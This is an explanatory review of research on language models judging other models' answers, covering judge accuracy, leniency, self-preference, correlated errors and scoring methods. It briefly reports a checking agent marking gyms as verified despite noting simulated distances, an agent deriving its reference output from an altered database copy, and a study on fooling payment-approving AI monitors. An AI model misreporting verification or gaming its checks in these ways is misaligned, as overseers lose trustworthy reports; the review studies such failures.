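One problem shows the difference between the two kinds of mistake. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question asks for the probability that the sum is even. The correct answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B noted correctly that 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and answered 100%. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge, noticed the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o, as agent, overlooked the case where both pick 2 but otherwise reasoned correctly, and answered 25/36. This time Qwen2.5-72B followed the agent's reasoning, agreed with each step and accepted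 the answer, although it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers checked this explanation by using GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. These surface errors were less frequent in the wrong answers of more capable agents. The errors that remain in a strong agent's wrong answers are more often bad assumptions near the start, which a judge can find only by questioning the set-up.

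Wrong labels may also contribute to the fall in TNR. Suppose the answer key or the grading software marks 1% of correct answers as wrong. These mislabelled answers make up about 1% of the answers marked wrong for an agent with 50% accuracy, but 16% for an agent with 95% accuracy. A judge that rightly accepts them gets a lower TNR. The researchers tried to limit such errors by checking the results with several answer checkers and two language models. Labelling errors can't explain most of the drop from 68% to 17%, since about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers would have to be correct.

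Leniency is harder to rule out. Strong agents write more convincing answers, right or wrong, so a judge may accept more of both without becoming worse at telling them apart. In signal detection terms, its criterion would fall while d′ stayed the same. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers, leniency alone would explain the observed fall in TNR only if it accepted 99.7% of Qwen3-32B's. If it accepted 98%, d′ would have dropped from 1.75 to 1.10. The two explanations differ by only about two percentage points of TPR because TPR is so close to its ceiling.

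Leniency of this kind explained a similar pattern in Iyengar's tests of scoring models. If leniency is also the cause here, giving the same judge stricter instructions should restore much of the lost TNR without lowering TPR much.

### When a better solver is a better judge

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better judges, and the relationship was nearly linear, as earlier studies had found. But when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear only for problems of medium difficulty.

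On medium problems (d between 0.4 and 0.5), balanced accuracy rose with the judge's own pass rate, with a correlation above 0.9, but the slope was shallow. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, while a model that solved about 50% reached roughly 0.7.

On hard problems (d between 0.1 and 0.3), judges' balanced accuracy in mathematics rose with capability at first, then levelled off at around 0.65. For example, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems with d between 0.2 and 0.3, and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. In the other two subject areas, capability made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that a judge needs to solve a large share of the problems before its verdicts become reliable, and none of the 15 models could do that here.

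On easy problems (d between 0.8 and 0.9), judging improved in line with solving up to a pass rate of about 0.9. Above that threshold, small differences in solving went with large differences in judging. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1. Solving ability no longer separates the candidates at that point, so an operator has to test them as judges, using answers from the agent they will check that are already known to be right or wrong.

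### A smaller agent under the same judge

Weak agents gain more from being checked than strong ones, because judges catch more of the weak agents' mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as judge on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems (d between 0.7 and 0.8). Without a judge, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the difference was 2.5 points, a reduction of about three quarters. The reduction was smaller over whole subject areas, where checking closed 30–50% of the gap for most pairs of agents.

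Verifier gain was highest for agents in the lower middle of the range, not for the very weakest. The mistakes of these lower-middle agents were still easy to spot, and the judge mostly accepted their correct answers.

A smaller agent doesn't necessarily lower the cost per accepted answer, because the judge rejects more of its work. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (a TPR of 0.9) and checks two hypothetical agents. The small agent is right 60% of the time, and the judge rejects 70% of its wrong answers. The large agent is right 70% of the time, and the judge rejects 50% of its wrong answers. Precision is almost the same, at 82% and 81%, but the judge accepts 66% of the small agent's answers and 78% of the large one's.

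The example's compute can be estimated from the sizes of the two Gemma models and the researchers' rough guess of 100 billion active parameters for GPT-4o. If agent and judge write equally long texts, the small agent's accepted answers take about 1% more compute than the large agent's. If the judge writes only 40% as much as the agent, they take 14% less. A large judge can easily offset the compute saved by a small agent, particularly when the judge writes long explanations.

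The researchers also measured compute for three Gemma2 agents, again counting both the agent's and the judge's. With Qwen3-32B as judge, the 2B model was the efficient choice on the easiest problems, the 9B model on fairly easy ones and the 27B model on hard ones (d between 0.3 and 0.4). They could predict the efficient choice for half of the problems by running the judge on the other half and picking the agent whose answers it judged most accurately.

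To choose a model by difficulty, an operator needs to know how hard a problem is without having its answer. Zhou and colleagues tried a cheap estimate that has Qwen2.5-3B answer each problem eight times and measures how much the answers vary:

estimated difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 8

Here pⱼ is the share of the eight attempts that gave answer j. Eight identical answers score 0, an even split between two answers scores 1/3, and eight different answers score 1. This estimate gave the same main patterns for problem difficulty and judge capability as the true pass rates. However, if a model gives the same wrong answer to a hard problem eight times, the estimate rates the problem as easy.

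### A weaker judge for the same agent

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B to test whether a cheap judge can replace an expensive one. The difference in verifier gain was small on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong agents. Both judges recognised correct answers well on the easy problems, and neither judged well on the hardest. With strong agents, both missed most of the mistakes. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest agent, both had a TNR below 0.5, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more errors than GPT-4o. GPT-4o kept a slight overall lead because it accepted more of the correct answers.

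Neither judge helped much in these situations. Verifier gain was at most 10 points with either judge on very easy and very hard problems, and it peaked at about 10 points with strong agents. So Qwen2.5-7B's ability to replace GPT-4o there is a weak reason to use it. The operator should first ask whether any judge is worth its compute.

A large judge helped most on problems that were difficult but not beyond its ability. In a separate test, GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest group of problems, and choosing it made little difference to the final accuracy. On the next-hardest group, labelled "hard", GPT-4o was clearly the better judge and raised final accuracy substantially, but it used more compute. The boundary between the two groups depends on the models, so a general rule such as "use a small judge for hard problems" would be risky. It is safer to test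 both judges on a sample of answers already known to be correct or incorrect, and to choose the smaller judge if their balanced accuracies are close.

### Using GPT-4o as judge instead of agent

An expensive model can also save money by checking a cheap model's answers instead of writing its own. In a case study on the same 181 problems, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o as agent with GPT-4o as judge of Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

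| Agent | Judge | Accuracy | GPT-4o tokens per answer | Qwen3-4B tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 93.8% | 0 | 551 |
| GPT-4o | none | 95.2% | 482 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

The pair was as accurate as GPT-4o alone and used 60% fewer GPT-4o tokens. The researchers conclude that operators who run small models themselves and pay for a large one by the token could save a lot of money.

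The real saving is probably smaller than 60%. The 193 tokens must be only what GPT-4o wrote, because the agent's answer, which the judge has to read, averages 551 tokens. Providers charge for reading too, usually at a lower rate. If reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, reading the answer adds the equivalent of 138 written tokens, and the saving falls to about 31%. The table gives tokens per checked answer, so the cost per accepted answer is higher.

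Qwen3-4B was already right 93.8% of the time without the judge. The judge added 1.6 points, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.4. In the other tests, judges were least useful in this situation, where the problems are easy for the agent and it makes few obvious mistakes. Many operators would do better to use Qwen3-4B alone and avoid paying for GPT-4o tokens. The case for the pair would be stronger if the agent's accuracy were too low to use without a judge.

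### Reasoning models and larger models

Most of the 15 models wrote fairly short explanations before their verdicts. Zhou and colleagues repeated two of the tests with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, in which the models reason at length first. Both again accepted more correct answers on easier problems and caught fewer mistakes from stronger agents, but their TNR also rose as problems became easier, which it hadn't done for the ordinary models. Long reasoning seems to help a judge find errors when the problem is within its ability.

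Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from July 2025, showed the same two patterns in mathematics. Both patterns also persisted when the judge was prompted to solve the problem first or to grade step by step.

Current models solve most of the mathematics that was hard for these 15 models, so the measured rates no longer apply to current models. The patterns might still hold on problems that current models find hard, because the proposed mechanisms depend on how capable the agent and judge are relative to the problem and to each other. For example, a judge of any generation can reliably check an answer against its own solution only if that solution is right.

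### Newer models as judges of research proposals

Research proposals are hard to judge even for models released in 2026. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. One agent, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the proposals, and most of the 19 judges were newer models. Because the judges chose between two proposals instead of accepting or rejecting each one, the test measures discrimination but not strictness.

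Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was very confident and scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Before the discussion and filtering, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance.

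The models agreed with the researchers between about 41% and 60% of the time, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%, although both did very well on general tests of agents. Greater capability at other work didn't bring better judgment here, and it hadn't on the hardest problems in the older experiment either.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of 19 independent guessers would average just under 60%. More encouragingly, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 60% and 69% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right.

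In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but this consideration drove 42% of the models' choices on those pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals also moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. An operator can reduce both problems without changing the judge by leaving out distracting context and averaging over both orders.

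A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong asked about web search and doubted that the resources were enough to form a considered opinion. The labels are also preferences, so the benchmark can't show which proposals would lead to better research.

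## Judges from the same model family and from other families

Zhou and colleagues varied how capable the agent and the judge were, but not how closely the two were related. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may also share mistakes. Lu and colleagues studied this in November 2025 with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 21 were post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which means their developers had trained them further to follow instructions or to reason. The other 16 were base models, which have only learned to predict text.

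The researchers compared how models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. The judges did not have the correct answers. The nine datasets covered school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, a logic problem called 3SAT, matrix multiplication, and four sets of questions on common sense, science and other knowledge.

Lu and colleagues counted base and post-trained versions of the same models as different families. The DeepSeek models in their study are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own R1 model. Some judges from "other families" were therefore closely related to the agent, so the study may understate the benefit of an unrelated judge.

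### Verifier gain and the limit on resampling

Verifier gain is the precision of the accepted answers minus the agent's own accuracy. It is the most that a system can gain by drawing new answers until the judge accepts one. This follows from Iyengar's formula in the first section, which gives the chance of ending on a correct answer as precision × (1 − (1 − a)^N), where a is the acceptance rate and N is the number of attempts. As N grows, this chance approaches the precision. More attempts can't raise that limit, because the judge's error rates stay the same.

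Lu and colleagues checked the formula on all 144 pairings of 12 small models. The agent kept answering until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten attempts. If the judge rejected them all, the last answer counted. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was considerably stronger after ten attempts than after three. The strict judge in the first section's worked example shows why, since under this procedure it would add 24 points of accuracy within three attempts and 32, nearly the limit, within ten.

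A high correlation shows that verifier gain ranks pairs well, but not that it correctly predicts the size of the improvement. Verifier gain can be too high when it is calculated over easy and hard problems together, because an agent gains nothing from retrying tasks it always fails. Iyengar avoids this by calculating the limit for each task and then averaging.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described the same limit a year before Lu and colleagues, using unit tests instead of a model judge. Agents wrote short programs until one passed a benchmark's original tests, and the researchers then ran the passing programs through a more thorough set of hidden tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole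 numbers.

Passing programs from weaker agents failed the hidden tests more often than those from stronger agents. Several of the weaker agents could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

Iyengar reports that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, passed the original tests of HumanEval, one of the two benchmarks, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, but both findings can be true because Iyengar counts the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues count the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. If a weak agent is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, 15% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong agent is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% are wrong. The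 tests catch a larger share of the weak agent's mistakes, but it makes so many that its accuracy is limited to 85%, below the strong agent's 90% without any tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the penalty for accepting a wrong program. Suppose accepting a correct program earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses c points, and giving up scores 0. Accepting a program then raises the expected score only if the chance that it is correct exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. At c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in this test, even with free compute. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

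### Larger judges and strictness

Among the 21 post-trained models, larger judges consistently rejected fewer correct answers. They often accepted more wrong answers too, as when DeepSeek models judged others in their family, but this pattern was not consistent. Lu and colleagues also found that judges that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

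When judging answers from its own model family, a more capable judge tended to accept more of both the correct and the incorrect ones, so it was more lenient. With other families' answers, it was better at telling the two apart. Neither result supports Chang's claim, based on GPT-5.1's performance as a judge, that stronger judges are stricter.

All the models in Chang's nine pairs came from one developer, OpenAI, and the main evidence was the low accuracy of GPT-5.1 when it judged itself. Leniency could also explain that result, because a retry loop stops at the first acceptance, and a judge that accepts its own wrong answers leaves them uncorrected. This pair's low token use on the easier problems would be consistent with leniency. Chang's tables don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so they can't show whether leniency was the cause.

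Self-checks are a poor test of how a judge's size affects its strictness, because the agent grows along with the judge. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger agents make mistakes that are harder to catch, which alone could make false acceptances more frequent. Lu and colleagues' results within families are more informative because they exclude self-checks. The largest judge in a family saw only answers from smaller agents, and the smallest judge saw only answers from larger ones, so larger judges should have had easier mistakes to catch. Where larger judges still accepted more mistakes, a likely explanation is that judges become more lenient towards models from their own family as they grow.

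### Gains within and across families

Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own outputs and usually largest when they judged outputs from other model families. Self-checks produced almost no gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which reason at length before answering, and somewhat more for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek already check their work while they answer, so a separate check adds little. To test this, they searched the agents' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of those from the two older families.

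The explanation is plausible, but a phrase count can't show whether these checks found any errors. Reasoning models also tend to be more accurate, which leaves a judge less to improve. For an agent that is right half the time, a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers by 19 points. With the same error rates, it adds 5 points for an agent that is right 90% of the time.

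When Qwen3 and DeepSeek models judged other families, the agents they judged included the weaker Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which had more room to improve. Some of the advantage of judging other families therefore probably comes from the choice of agents. A cleaner experiment would keep the agent fixed and compare two equally capable judges, one from the agent's family and one from another.

Post-training improved Qwen3's accuracy as an agent by 35.4% on average and Qwen2.5's by 8.2%. In self-checks, the post-trained models accepted more wrong answers than their base versions and gained less from the checks. Both improved as judges of other families, especially Qwen3. Post-training changes both the agent and the judge in a self-check, so the self-check results don't show that it makes a model a worse judge. The agents stay mostly the same when the models judge other families, so the improvement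 there is better evidence that post-training makes a model a better judge.

### Similar solutions and self-preference

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions are, which is a more precise measure than a family label. They used a separate model to convert each solution into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaged the similarity of the two models' vectors over all problems. They did this for 132 pairs of small models, 24 within families and 108 across them.

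Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the agent's, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose, but within families the gain was too small to show a clear trend. Higher similarity was also associated with more false acceptances under a second measure, based on the probability the judge assigned to the agent's wording.

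The link with verifier gain is harder to interpret than the link with false acceptances. Two accurate models often write similar solutions because both are right, and no judge can improve an accurate agent's results much.

A judge can be too lenient towards answers like its own for two reasons. It may share the agent's blind spots and miss the mistake, or it may favour text that resembles its own, a bias called self-preference. In signal detection terms, shared blind spots reduce discrimination, and self-preference lowers the threshold for acceptance. Stricter instructions may correct a low threshold, but they can't give the judge knowledge it lacks.

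Self-preference also occurs in much newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A general preference for AI-written text would produce the same result, so the finding doesn't show that a model from another developer would judge more fairly.

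### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Lu and colleagues also found that gains varied by task and were largest on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT. In a 3SAT problem, the solver looks for true or false values that satisfy every condition in a list. The solver may have to try many combinations to find them, but a judge can check a proposed solution by going through the list once.

Checking a matrix product takes about as much arithmetic as calculating it. On questions about science or common knowledge, the judge needs mostly the same facts as the agent. Checking brought smaller gains on these tasks, and self-checks brought little gain on any task. Competition mathematics was an outlier in these comparisons, possibly because some models had seen similar problems in training.

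### Shared errors and additional opinions

A second judge is useful only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Wang and colleagues put this as a formula, where M₁ and M₂ are the events that the first and the second judge miss an error:

P(both miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁)

If one judge misses 20% of wrong answers and a second judge independently misses 20%, only 4% get past both. If the second judge instead misses 80% of the errors that the first missed, 16% get past both. A weaker second judge that misses 40% of all errors, independently of the first, would let 8% through, so in this example independence matters more than capability.

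In Iyengar's data, extra judge calls added little on competition mathematics. Each call went to a judge picked at random from a panel of eight, and the majority verdict decided whether an answer was accepted. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The share of tasks that ended with a correct answer changed by at most 0.3 points, because most of the panel accepted many of the same wrong answers. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls raised that share by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on how many answers the agent had produced.

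Judges also share errors when they rely on the same evidence. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

The language model that annotated the runs estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 70 runs, or 74%. Nobody reran the tasks with such a judge, so its real success rate is unknown.

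A judge from the agent's own model family can be independent in this sense if it consults a different source. It may then catch a mistake that two unrelated models could both make after reading the same outdated document. Wang and colleagues cite Luca Zanolini's 2026 study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors went through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule.

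A second review still adds somewhat more new findings when a different model does it than when the same model repeats it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that pairs of reviews found. Two reviews by the same model had 52.2% of their combined findings in common, and two by different models had 37–46%. These figures don't measure how often both reviews missed the same defect.

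*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a larger advantage in a task that involved picking the best of several answers from one model. When the model chose among its own answers, it achieved almost none of the possible improvement on any benchmark, and sometimes did worse than no selection. A panel of independently trained models achieved all of it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. With 12 answers per problem, the panel beat a simple vote among the model's own answers by 20 percentage points, which is only six problems because the competition has 30. A panel also provides more opinions and possibly more capable models, so the result can't be attributed to independence alone.

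Errors from unrelated models may also become more correlated as the models improve. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites a 2025 analysis of over 350 models, largely on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random errors would coincide a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors, so the benefit of a judge from another family may be smaller today than for Lu and colleagues' models.

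An operator can measure the overlap directly by collecting wrong answers from the agent and counting how many each candidate judge accepts. If the system already has a judge, the wrong answers to use are those it has accepted.

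## Spending more compute on each verdict instead of using a larger judge

An operator can sometimes improve a small or mid-tier judge without replacing it. The judge can reason for longer, assess one criterion at a time or give several verdicts, and the system can use the probabilities the judge assigns to possible scores. Most of these methods use more compute per verdict, so the operator has to weigh their cost against that of a larger judge.

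### One-word verdicts and long reasoning

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge either gave a one-word verdict, with a limit of 10 tokens, or had up to 8,192 tokens to reason first. The answers came from two agents, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, on eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judges saw the correct answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers instead of finding errors themselves. These are the accuracies of ten of the judges:

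| Judge | Parameters | One-word verdict | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 89.0% | 87.4% |
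| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.6% | 87.2% |

On average, long reasoning helped the smallest judges and made those with 8 billion parameters or more slightly worse. The effect also varied by subject. Of the 13 judges that ran in both modes, eight did better on mathematics with one-word verdicts, and eight did better on general questions with long reasoning. When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length, it fell from 97.7% to 91.6% on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, but rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

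Small differences near the top of the table may mean little. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, six judges from two families all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with long reasoning. The scores may be low because the software that labelled the agents' answers as right or wrong misread many of them. Laddha and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the common sense that the questions require, but the judges were given the correct option, and such similar scores would be surprising if each judge were making its own mistakes.

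The experiment also can't show how much reasoning a judge needs when it isn't given the correct answer. Long reasoning probably helps more in that case, since Zhou and colleagues' reasoning judges, which weren't given the correct answer, caught more mistakes when the problems were within their ability.

Laddha and colleagues estimate that one-word verdicts are nearly 800 times cheaper than reasoned ones. They leave out the cost of reading the answer and assume that a reasoning judge uses all 8,192 tokens. If the judge reads 800 tokens, the reasoning takes 500 tokens, and reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, a reasoned verdict costs as much as writing 700 tokens. A one-word verdict costs as much as writing 210, which makes it 3.3 times cheaper.

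Long reasoning can also make a judge more sensitive to its instructions. When told to be strict, Phi-4-mini lost 1.4 points with one-word verdicts and 11.9 points with long reasoning, because it began to doubt correct answers. But the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B varied less across six sets of instructions when they reasoned at length. An operator who adjusts strictness through the prompt should therefore test the new wording at the token limit the judge will run with.

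### Using the probabilities behind a score

A judge that scores answers usually prints one number, such as 4 out of 5. Before it prints the number, the model assigns a probability to every possible score, and an ordinary system ignores all but the printed one. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the whole distribution to choose the best of several attempts at a task:

1. The judge reads the task, one criterion and two attempts, and rates each attempt on a 20-level scale.
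2. The system reads the probability of each level and calculates the expected score, Σ p(g) × g, where p(g) is the probability of level g.
3. The judge repeats this for several criteria and several times for each criterion. The system averages the results and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1.
4. The system turns the difference between two scores R into a preference for attempt A over attempt B, 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).
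5. After a tournament of such comparisons, the system submits the attempt with the highest average preference.

As a small example, take a five-level scale. The judge gives attempt A a probability of 0.6 for a score of 5, 0.3 for 4 and 0.1 for 3. For attempt B, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An ordinary judge that prints the likeliest score gives both attempts a 5, which is a tie. The expected scores are

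A: 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.5

B: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.3

These rescale to 0.875 and 0.825, which gives a preference of 0.512 for A. Even the largest possible difference, between 1 and 0, gives a preference of only 0.73. The preference is useful for ranking but is not a realistic probability that A is better.

Kwok and colleagues show the effect on two real attempts to speed up a database query without changing its output. In one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs. In the other, the agent obtained its reference output from an altered copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, judged the pair 100 times. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have made it right about 56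 times. With expected scores, it was right 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on the 20-level scale.

On pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, comparing one expected score per attempt picked the right attempt 74.7% of the time. Averaging 16 evaluations raised this to 77.5%. The gain from a finer scoring scale is less certain. Kwok and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% between the coarsest and finest scales, but the scores' signal-to-noise ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the differences between scores are normally distributed, that increase would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

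### What the tournament costs and gains

Comparing every pair among 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons. The tournament needs fewer because each attempt first meets only two others, once in each position, so that any preference for the attempt shown first cancels out. The system then picks k leaders and compares the other attempts only with them. For N attempts, this takes at most

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

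comparisons, or 74 for 20 attempts and three leaders.

In a test with 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs raised this to 67.4% and took 13,111 comparisons in total. A tournament with one leader reached 65.8% with 2,570 comparisons. It achieved 89% of the gain with a fifth of the comparisons.

Kwok and colleagues also compared their method with an ordinary judge that scores each answer separately, and with V1, an earlier method that compares answers in pairs. HMMT is a mathematics competition like AIME, and SWE-Bench Lite is a set of software issues:

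| Method | Checks for N answers | SWE-Bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0 | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary judge | N | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| V1 | 3N | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 2N | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

The new method beat the ordinary judge on all three, but each of its checks reads two answers, so it did about four times as much reading. V1 did equally well on HMMT, so some of the gain also comes from comparing answers side by side. If the AIME set has the usual 30 problems, the new method's advantage over the ordinary judge there is two problems.

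In the main benchmark tests, a cheap judge improved the results of much stronger agents. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench V2 task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, or about three more of the 89 tasks, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini chose among one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen patches solved 78.2% of tasks, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three agents, 76.8% for the best of them and 84.4% for a perfect judge. On MedAgentBench, which simulates work with patient records, the method raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

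The standard setting behind these gains used three criteria and eight repeats, which makes 24 evaluations per comparison. Five attempts form ten pairs, so comparing every pair would take 240 evaluations per task. Calculating the expected score adds almost no compute to an evaluation, and an operator can use it without the repeats.

The largest gain over ordinary scores came on a different kind of task, in which Qwen 3.6 35B watched two videos of a robot and judged which one showed more progress. It was right 70.8% of the time with ordinary scores, 81.5% with a single expected score and 87.4% with eight.

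### Repeated evaluations compared with a larger judge

Kwok and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 as a judge on the Terminal-Bench pairs. OpenAI doesn't reveal the probabilities of its scores, so GPT-5.5 gave whole numbers from 1 to 10. In a second version, Gemini 2.5 Flash read GPT-5.5's reasoning and supplied expected scores. Kwok and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the right attempt scored higher, which makes every tie a failure. A real system can break ties with a coin toss, so the third row below adds half of them back:

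| Judge | 1 evaluation | 16 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, expected scores | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5, whole numbers, ties as failures | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.5, whole numbers, coin toss for ties | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5's reasoning, Gemini's expected scores | 80.1% | 81.2% |

When ties count as failures, Gemini's expected scores seem to match GPT-5.5 in a single evaluation. When a coin toss decides ties, GPT-5.5 scores almost six points higher, and one of its evaluations beats 16 of Gemini's. Asking Gemini about three criteria separately and combining the scores raised its result to 78.3%, still below GPT-5.5.

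The coin toss also removes the apparent benefit of passing GPT-5.5's reasoning to Gemini. Expected scores are therefore most useful for a judge that often ties. Gemini's ordinary scores tied on 26.7% of pairs in a single evaluation, compared with 10.9% for GPT-5.5's.

The smaller judge may still be better value if its price is low enough. Sixteen evaluations by the smaller judge save money only if each costs less than a sixteenth of one by the larger judge, and in this test they gave lower accuracy.

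### Several criteria in one call

Judging each criterion separately multiplies the number of calls, and the judge has to reread the same material each time. Many operators therefore put several criteria into one call. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects accuracy. The researchers collected 2,458 cases in which a judge had to decide whether a piece of work met one criterion, such as whether an agent had read a file before editing it. Human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. About two thirds of the cases concerned research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens. The rest concerned records of coding agents at work, which averaged 49,400 tokens.

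When each call checked one criterion, the choice of judge mattered much more for coding than for research. On research reports, the small model Qwen3.5-9B reached a balanced accuracy of 88.1%, and the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 94.7%. On coding records, Qwen3.5-9B reached 71.6%, and the best judge, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%.

Peng and colleagues then gave six judges two to five criteria per call, using a fifth of the cases. On research reports, the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding records, all six judges lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4, which would leave GLM-5.1 no better than chance. Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3% on the full set of coding cases with one criterion per call, so a 19.7-point loss would put it below the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

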